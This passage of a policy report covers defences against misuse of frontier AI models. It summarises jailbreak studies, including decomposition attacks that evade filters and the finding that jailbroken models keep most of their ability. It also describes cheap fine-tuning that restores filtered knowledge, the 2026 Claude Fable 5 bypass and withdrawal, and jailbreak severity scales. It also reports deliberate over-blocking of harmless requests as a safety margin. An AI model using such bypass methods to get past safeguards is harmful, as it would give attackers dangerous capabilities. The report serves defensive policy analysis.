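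In the experiment, smaller models played the attacker, and multiple-choice questions stood in for dangerous knowledge. On biology, asking only for harmless-looking pieces leaked an average of 0.95 with one attacking model, against 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. With another attacking model, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. The filter also flagged the harmless-looking approach less often. On chemistry, the difference was statistically clear with only one of the two models. The experiment is weak evidence about today's production classifiers because its filter was a small, openly available one from 2024. Picking the right answer from a list is also much easier than building a weapon.

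Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful, including for honest users. Anthropic accepted such a loss of usefulness with Claude Fable 5's broad block on biology. The harmless answers may also help a different model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes a study in which they improved an openly available model's performance on chemical weapons tasks.

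### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Defenders have hoped that jailbreaking a model would also make it less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax" in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse mathematics questions and found that jailbreaking them reduced accuracy by up to 92%. Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4, which support the case for general release, also found large losses.

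More recent evidence from Anthropic undermines that hope. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

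Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to reason at length, and still did better on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy questions and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall.

The automated technique that AISI had announced reduced Opus 4.6's ability by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues also tried it with 25 harmful biology prompts on three models guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. The latest classifier failed to block between 92% and 100% of the exchanges. Those figures would also include exchanges in which the model itself refused, so the attacker did not necessarily get a useful answer each time. The researchers also found that versions of the attack that were better at evading the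 classifier did not reduce the model's ability any further, so defenders cannot count on stronger attacks making the model less capable.

The next-best jailbreak got past the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models, and those models lost 10–14% of their ability. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers at all, so the small average loss for Opus 4.6 partly reflects attacks that would fail in practice.

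The study covers one company's models, and it measured lost ability with harmless questions, assuming that the results carry over to harmful ones. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 fell by an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. A weapons project may be more like that task than like a quiz, so jailbreaks may still reduce a model's ability on the tasks that matter most. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop citing this loss of ability as evidence that a model is safe to release, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, and it removes one of the more reassuring arguments for layered safeguards.

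### The price of breaking in

A safeguard that can be broken is still useful if it makes an attack hard enough. People judge a lock by how long it delays a burglar, and a border check by how much harder and riskier it makes smuggling. FAR.AI takes the same approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says that "Every frontier AI model has a price to break" and judges models by whether that price is high enough. In its tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood about 1,500 combinations of mostly known jailbreaks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The tests left out attacks that adapt after each refusal, so the two models that held up met a minimum standard but could still be broken by a more patient attacker.

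Developers are starting to grade jailbreaks in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft covers cyber attacks and scores each jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: the capability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works on, how easily others can use it, and how easily they can find it. Capability counts most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for it.

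Gleave came to this view after spending much of a decade arguing that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it, at least where an attacker needs detailed help over many exchanges. For such an attack to succeed, the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep working towards it through thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He remains pessimistic about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses, where monitors have less to detect.

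The comparison with locks works less well for rare catastrophes. A burglar has to pick each lock separately, whereas the effort of finding a universal jailbreak falls mainly on the first person to do it. Burglaries are also frequent and individually limited in harm, so a lock that stops 99 burglars out of 100 does most of what its owner wants. A safeguard that stops the same share of attackers is far less adequate if the one who gets through could start an epidemic. Insurers can learn from thousands of burglaries which locks are worth buying, but nobody can safely learn by trial and error how hard a jailbreak needs to be to prevent epidemics.

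The effort needed to break a safeguard deters some people more than others. It can keep out an impulsive beginner, and a government weapons programme has its own scientists and needs the model less. The lock analogy is most likely to fail for a group that is patient and committed, has some technical training but not enough to work alone, and can get a universal jailbreak from someone else.

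## The case for withholding the capability from the model or from most users

*Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, argues that a jailbreak is of little use against a model that never learned the dangerous subject. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep hazardous knowledge out of public models. Developers can also keep the capability but give unrestricted use of it only to people they have checked. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for cyber security, whereas most published research on removing knowledge has used small models.

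### Removing knowledge in training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Developers can use data filtering, which deletes hazardous documents from that collection before pretraining, or unlearning, which leaves them in and trains the finished model to do badly on the subject.

Unlearning is cheaper because it avoids a new pretraining run, but it tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on text about the forbidden subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

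To test whether filtering lasts longer, the researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter searched each document for terms on a blocklist drawn from papers on hazardous biology. The strictest version deleted every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the losses there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

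They measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of general knowledge. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

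Anthropic's own experiment, from the same month, had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced a model's score on hazardous CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

General scores did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, do not give the share of documents they removed, and leave resistance to retraining for later work. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents did not help when they added it as a second check on real ones, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. An authority approving a filter would therefore need tests of the finished model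 as well as the classifier's accuracy.

It would also need more disclosure than developers now offer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, particularly for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, a *Deep Ignorance* researcher, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

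### Larger models and cheap retraining

Filtering training data seems to remove more of a capability as models grow, at least over the sizes researchers have tried. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute for a hazardous subject. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After word and phrase filtering, it did only as well as one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With this second method, the model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably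 worse at other subjects.

The trend also appears in models trained on proteins instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same skill could help someone design a pathogen. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models.

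Restoring that performance was cheap, however. For the largest model, it took 12–20 hours on a single advanced chip and cost $47–79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Resisting ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is impressive compared with unlearning, but it would therefore hardly hinder somebody who has the weights and the right data.

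The data may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. This protects protein models less, because the missing sequences come from standard scientific databases. The attacker must also be able to retrain the model. Someone who uses a closed model through a chat window cannot do this unless the developer offers fine-tuning or a thief has taken the weights. Filtering may therefore be more durable in closed models, although researchers have promoted it mainly for open ones.

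Nobody has published a test of these trends in frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless documents that pass the filter. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, thinks that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

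### Putting the knowledge where it can come out

Filtering depends on recognising hazardous documents, which is difficult when the text is in many languages and when harmfulness depends on context (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Loosening the threshold to keep more useful science also lets more dangerous text through.

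One proposal is to reserve a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as covering that subject, only the reserved part changes. After training, the developer sets that part's parameters to zero. Mislabelled documents do less damage than under filtering, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. Researchers tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, removing its knowledge of biology. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore that knowledge, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after a leading unlearning method. The technique used about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

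Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules beside the main block, or core, in each layer of the network. The combined output is

output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

Here x is the input, E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core's switch is always 1. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared parts of the network learn from them only some of the time. Setting the virology switch to 0 after training turns the module off.

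One training run with modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language produces 16 versions of a model, because each module can be on or off. A developer could offer virology to a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else, without paying to train two models. Across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and both removed more from larger models. With half the labels missing, GRAM removed much more than filtering. An 800-million-parameter model trained with GRAM was then as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Both kept some ability in those subjects, although part of it is probably a general grasp of language.

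The retraining test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also have not tested how well the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

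For developers who would rather not train a new model, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move an existing model's hazardous knowledge into "experts", sections of the network that handle only some inputs, and then delete those experts. Deletion alone still left 30.5–36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score in the rest of the model, which a further clean-up had to remove. This is some evidence that knowledge is harder to isolate once it has spread through a network.

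### What removal leaves behind

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, stopped them from using the passages. But every defence failed when the attackers combined fine-tuning with the passages.

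O'Brien and colleagues answer that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a beginner may not understand a paper they find, and a capable model could explain it, connect it with others and suggest what went wrong in an experiment. The researchers designed their test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the test shows that filtered models can look up an answer, but not that they can turn scattered papers into a workable plan.

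Hacking is an even worse fit for removal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise facts found in a small share of documents, and much less well on broad tendencies. By that reasoning, a step in a virology protocol is a good candidate for filtering, but the ability to find flaws in software is a poor one because it draws on the same understanding of code that programmers use to fix them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap so heavily. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core of the model still learned from ordinary code. They counted removal as successful if the model got worse at predicting the text of such papers, and did not test whether it also got worse at breaking into a computer.

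### One model under two names

A developer that cannot remove a capability from a model can still restrict who has access to that capability. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

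Only filters separate Fable 5's users from the full capability, so a reliable jailbreak would give an attacker much of what Mythos 5 gives a trusted customer. But offering both models allows the public filters to be stricter, because some of the people who need the blocked functions can get them through Mythos 5.

This helps most with requests that the same words could make innocent or criminal. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

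- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing an exploit or testing a system by breaking into it. Security professionals do this every day.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share, as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws or analysing logs.

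In the high-risk group, an attack differs from a legitimate test in who is doing the work and whether the system's owner has authorised it. The conversation contains only the user's claims about these facts, so a better classifier for reading it would not solve the problem. Anthropic therefore plans to block the whole group in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to "known good actors".

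### How OpenAI divides access to Astra

OpenAI runs its vetted access for cyber security through a programme called Daybreak. It released GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak customers on 3 September 2026, before wider availability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version has standard safeguards, and approval at the programme's lower tier, Blue, does not change them. OpenAI loosens them only for customers at the higher tier, Red:

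| Access | Cyber safeguards on Astra | What else the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Standard | Nothing further |
| Daybreak Blue | Standard | Fewer refusals on some other models, for verified defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a separate approval |

GPT-5.6 Cyber can find previously unknown flaws and develop exploit chains, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI introduced it in August 2026, when many defenders were finding that frontier models often refused their requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

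Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the defensive work they want to do, and OpenAI does not approve them automatically. Individuals may have to verify their identity, while companies can go through a review of the whole organisation. OpenAI requires both to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even a Red customer has to switch Daybreak on for the request, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A company's routine use can therefore stay under the standard safeguards.

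Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5 to a narrower group of users and worked with the US government on the deployment. The trade publication VKTR reported that the company planned to extend access to more cyber security organisations and some life-science researchers.

### Stolen accounts and excluded defenders

A login to a vetted account could be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. The model answers without the public version's restrictions, and the requests do not trigger the refusals that would draw attention to someone probing that version. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that from June 2026 organisations using GPT-5.5-Cyber had to adopt phishing-resistant logins, such as hardware keys. These make it harder to steal a password, but they do not stop an approved employee from misusing the account.

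Permission is harder to check than identity. A developer can confirm that somebody works for a security company, but may have no way of knowing whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. The developer can at least watch vetted accounts more closely, since there are far fewer of them than public ones.

Selecting users also gives some an advantage over others. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cyber security ecosystem. That is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours large security firms over a small hospital or an independent researcher, who must then defend their systems with weaker tools. Access could also come to depend on nationality, which developers are poorly prepared to check. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone when a US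 order barred foreigners, because it could not tell which users were citizens.

### Which measure suits which hazard

Developers of open-weight models have to rely mainly on removing the hazardous capability from the model itself. People who download the model can delete any classifier and train away refusals, and the developer cannot vet users it never sees. Removal is the most robust safeguard available for these models, even if someone with suitable data can undo it for less than $100.

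For biology on a closed model, filtering and classifiers cover different weaknesses. Filtering reduces what a jailbreak can extract, and classifiers can catch hazardous material that a user pastes in or the model finds online. Filtered models can still use text supplied to them, which might become useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory.

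Removing a capability would also give an approving authority a different kind of evidence than blocking it. Red-teaming a blocked model shows how long particular testers failed to get past its filters. If testers with full access to the weights cannot restore a removed capability after extensive fine-tuning, that is better evidence that the model lacks it, and a new jailbreak would be less likely to overturn the finding. No developer has published such evidence for a frontier model.

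In cyber security, developers largely rely on vetting instead of blocking for professionals who qualify, while filters still apply to everyone else. An authority would therefore have to examine the version for vetted users separately, because its safety depends less on resistance to jailbreaks than on how the developer admits users, protects their accounts and notices when one of them attacks a system without permission.

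## Whether any jailbreak should end an approval: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because outside researchers had bypassed its cyber safeguards and the US government had responded with an export control order. The model returned on 1 July. This is probably the closest example of an authority ending an approval over a jailbreak, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed in any way that mattered. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the breach look minor. The government's reasons are known mostly from officials quoted in the press.

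### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints most of the company's later defence of the release. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said it had warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

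Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, which draws on reports by American news organisations. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether that request prompted Amazon's tests.

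Accounts of the next day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the earlier talks dealt only with the bypass and the ultimatum came at the end. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the White House had never raised it and that the company blocks access from inside China.

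The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

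The order therefore had a much wider effect than its wording required. The bypass concerned Fable 5's filters, but American security teams also lost access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version they used.

### What the bypass proved

Anthropic said that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company then examined a report that it believed had prompted the order. It said that the vulnerabilities described in the report were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

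Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. When Anthropic asked eight models to reproduce the code that exploited one of these vulnerabilities, all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

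Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped to establish bug bounties, said she was the only external expert to have read the report. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she thought no jailbreak had taken place, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, instead reported her view as being that the jailbreak was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. The two accounts differ on whether the safeguards failed, and only Kahn's raises the question of whether a failure justified withdrawing the model.

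More than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter against the restrictions. Moussouris, one of the signatories, wrote that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. She had earlier helped renegotiate an international agreement on export controls for dual-use software, which gained exemptions for defensive research. She therefore knew the subject well but already had a settled view on it. Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives. CyberScoop quotes him saying that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic".

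Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. If researchers try a bypass only on easy vulnerabilities, weaker models will be able to match the results. A harder test would be to check whether Fable 5, with the same bypass, can find vulnerabilities that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique gave access to only one kind of routine defensive work, but its account gives no results from such a test.

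### The terms of the return

The government allowed some US organisations to return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, independently verified this figure. Anthropic's own post says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, so the 99% is best read as the company's number. It also covers only one known technique, and an attacker would presumably try variations. Later independent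 testing was reassuring on that point, since *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user could still get much the same answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the answer was harmless, but it also means that the repair mainly made Fable 5 behave as Anthropic had said it would and did little to reduce what an attacker could obtain.

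Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, along with any new safeguards, which the government can test independently;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
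- work towards a shared but voluntary standard for the industry.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety. In a letter, he reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity. No published rule set out what would make the government withdraw its approval again.

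### GPT-5.6 and limits before release

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next models. On 26 June OpenAI announced a preview of the GPT-5.6 series for a "small group of trusted partners". Only the largest of the three models in the series, Sol, advanced the frontier. The Center for AI Safety reports that the government was concerned about cyber security, as it had been with Anthropic, and wanted time for safety evaluations before the public got access.

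OpenAI complied, but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". It called the limited preview a short-term step and, like Anthropic, said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for later models.

The reports of the GPT-5.6 request do not mention a jailbreak. The government seems to have acted on what the model could do and the possibility that its safeguards would fail, so OpenAI had to wait for evidence that Anthropic had not needed before its release. Delaying a launch is less disruptive than withdrawing a product that people already depend on. But a delay does not settle what should happen if somebody finds a jailbreak after testing, as Amazon did with a model that the government had helped to test.

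### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on how it sets its classifiers. Requests about computer security range from plainly harmless ones, such as fixing a known bug, to plainly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, which could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic wants to block both the ambiguous and the harmful requests. If it placed the cut-off right where the ambiguous ones begin, small classifier errors would let some ambiguous requests through.

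It therefore places the cut-off further towards the harmless end and blocks a band of requests that are probably fine, called the safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but annoys more honest users. Anthropic made Fable 5's cyber margin much wider than that of any earlier model, and accepted the complaints so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. Anthropic can adjust the width, and it later changed its biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests than they did at launch.

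Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the cut-off they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request. The answer is very unlikely to be harmful.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

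The company put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor group. That is a reasonable reading of Amazon's finding, but the company's own definitions allow another. Its explanation of the margin gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of the ambiguous requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Under its four groups of cyber requests, finding vulnerabilities is low risk and overlaps with the margin if other models can find them too, but is high risk if other models cannot easily find them. Exploit development is also in the high-risk group, and Amazon's researchers had got the model to write one exploit demonstration.

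The demonstration involved a type of activity that Anthropic meant to block. It counts as minor only because weaker models could produce the same code. Whether a jailbreak falls inside the margin can therefore depend on what other models on the market can do, as well as on what the jailbroken model did.

### Any jailbreak, or only a dangerous one

An authority might allow a model to stay on sale only as long as its safeguards hold. Under a strict reading of that condition, Amazon's finding would end the approval, because the model did something its developer had set the safeguards to prevent. Under a looser reading, the approval would stand, because an attacker gained nothing that weaker models did not already offer.

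The strict reading is easier to apply. An official can run the reported technique and see whether the model answers, without estimating how much the answer would help a criminal or relying on the developer's judgment. It also lets officials act on a first report, when researchers have usually demonstrated the bypass on only a few examples and nobody knows how much more it would unlock. Waiting for a full assessment might leave a serious vulnerability open.

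But narrow jailbreaks are so common that the strict reading would make lasting approval almost impossible. It would also punish developers for caution. If one company's model blocks only harmful requests, a second company might sell an equally capable model that also blocks a wide safety margin of harmless ones. A user who tricks the second model into answering a question from that margin would end its approval, even though the first model would answer the same question for anybody who asked. Developers would sensibly respond by removing the margin, which would make harmful jailbreaks easier.

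The looser reading avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, and the developer will usually have the best evidence and the most to lose. Anthropic's own definition of a jailbreak has varied. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's finding would not meet that definition, yet Anthropic later described it as a minor jailbreak. If an authority made "no jailbreaks" a condition of approval without defining the word, it would leave much of the decision to the company.

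The looser reading seems to be the better test for ending an approval, though the strict one has some merit as a test for opening an investigation. An authority could require the developer to show within a few days how much a reported technique unlocks, and suspend the model if the developer could not or if the technique unlocked something dangerous. The government suspended Fable 5 first and investigated afterwards. That might have been justified if officials had good evidence that a hostile group was already using the bypass, but nobody has made such evidence public.

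### Anthropic's severity scale

Part of the difficulty in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. In July Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it developed with partners including Amazon.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

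- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for work at the level of a human expert, or work that greatly speeds experts up, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort somebody who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
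- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find can score 0.

Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if it is more dangerous in combination with another, but they cannot lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, and the kind of database attack found in common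 tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging program that much other software relied on, which became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary AI model, which then finds the flaw.

If this happens in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell under the draft's assumptions, so the capability gain is well above zero and the assessor goes on to the other axes. A technique that could find only this one flaw would score 0 for breadth, which would limit the total score. But the draft allows assessors to raise the level when a jailbreak reveals a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, which Log4Shell would have been.

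If the same thing happens today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner can detect the flaw and anyone can read about it. The assessor therefore stops at CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works at the first attempt, because those axes no longer count. The model did the same thing on both dates, and only the alternatives available to an attacker changed.

Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 as well, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. In that case, a jailbreak at the bottom of the scale kept a leading model off the market for more than two weeks. A common scale might have helped the company make that argument on 12 June. But it would not have settled what the government should do, because the draft sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks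 as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released its draft framework as version 1.0 in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Until then the Forum advises against relying on it.

The first two of the framework's four components measure severity and the others measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of the scale for each:

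| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesigning it |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
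| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

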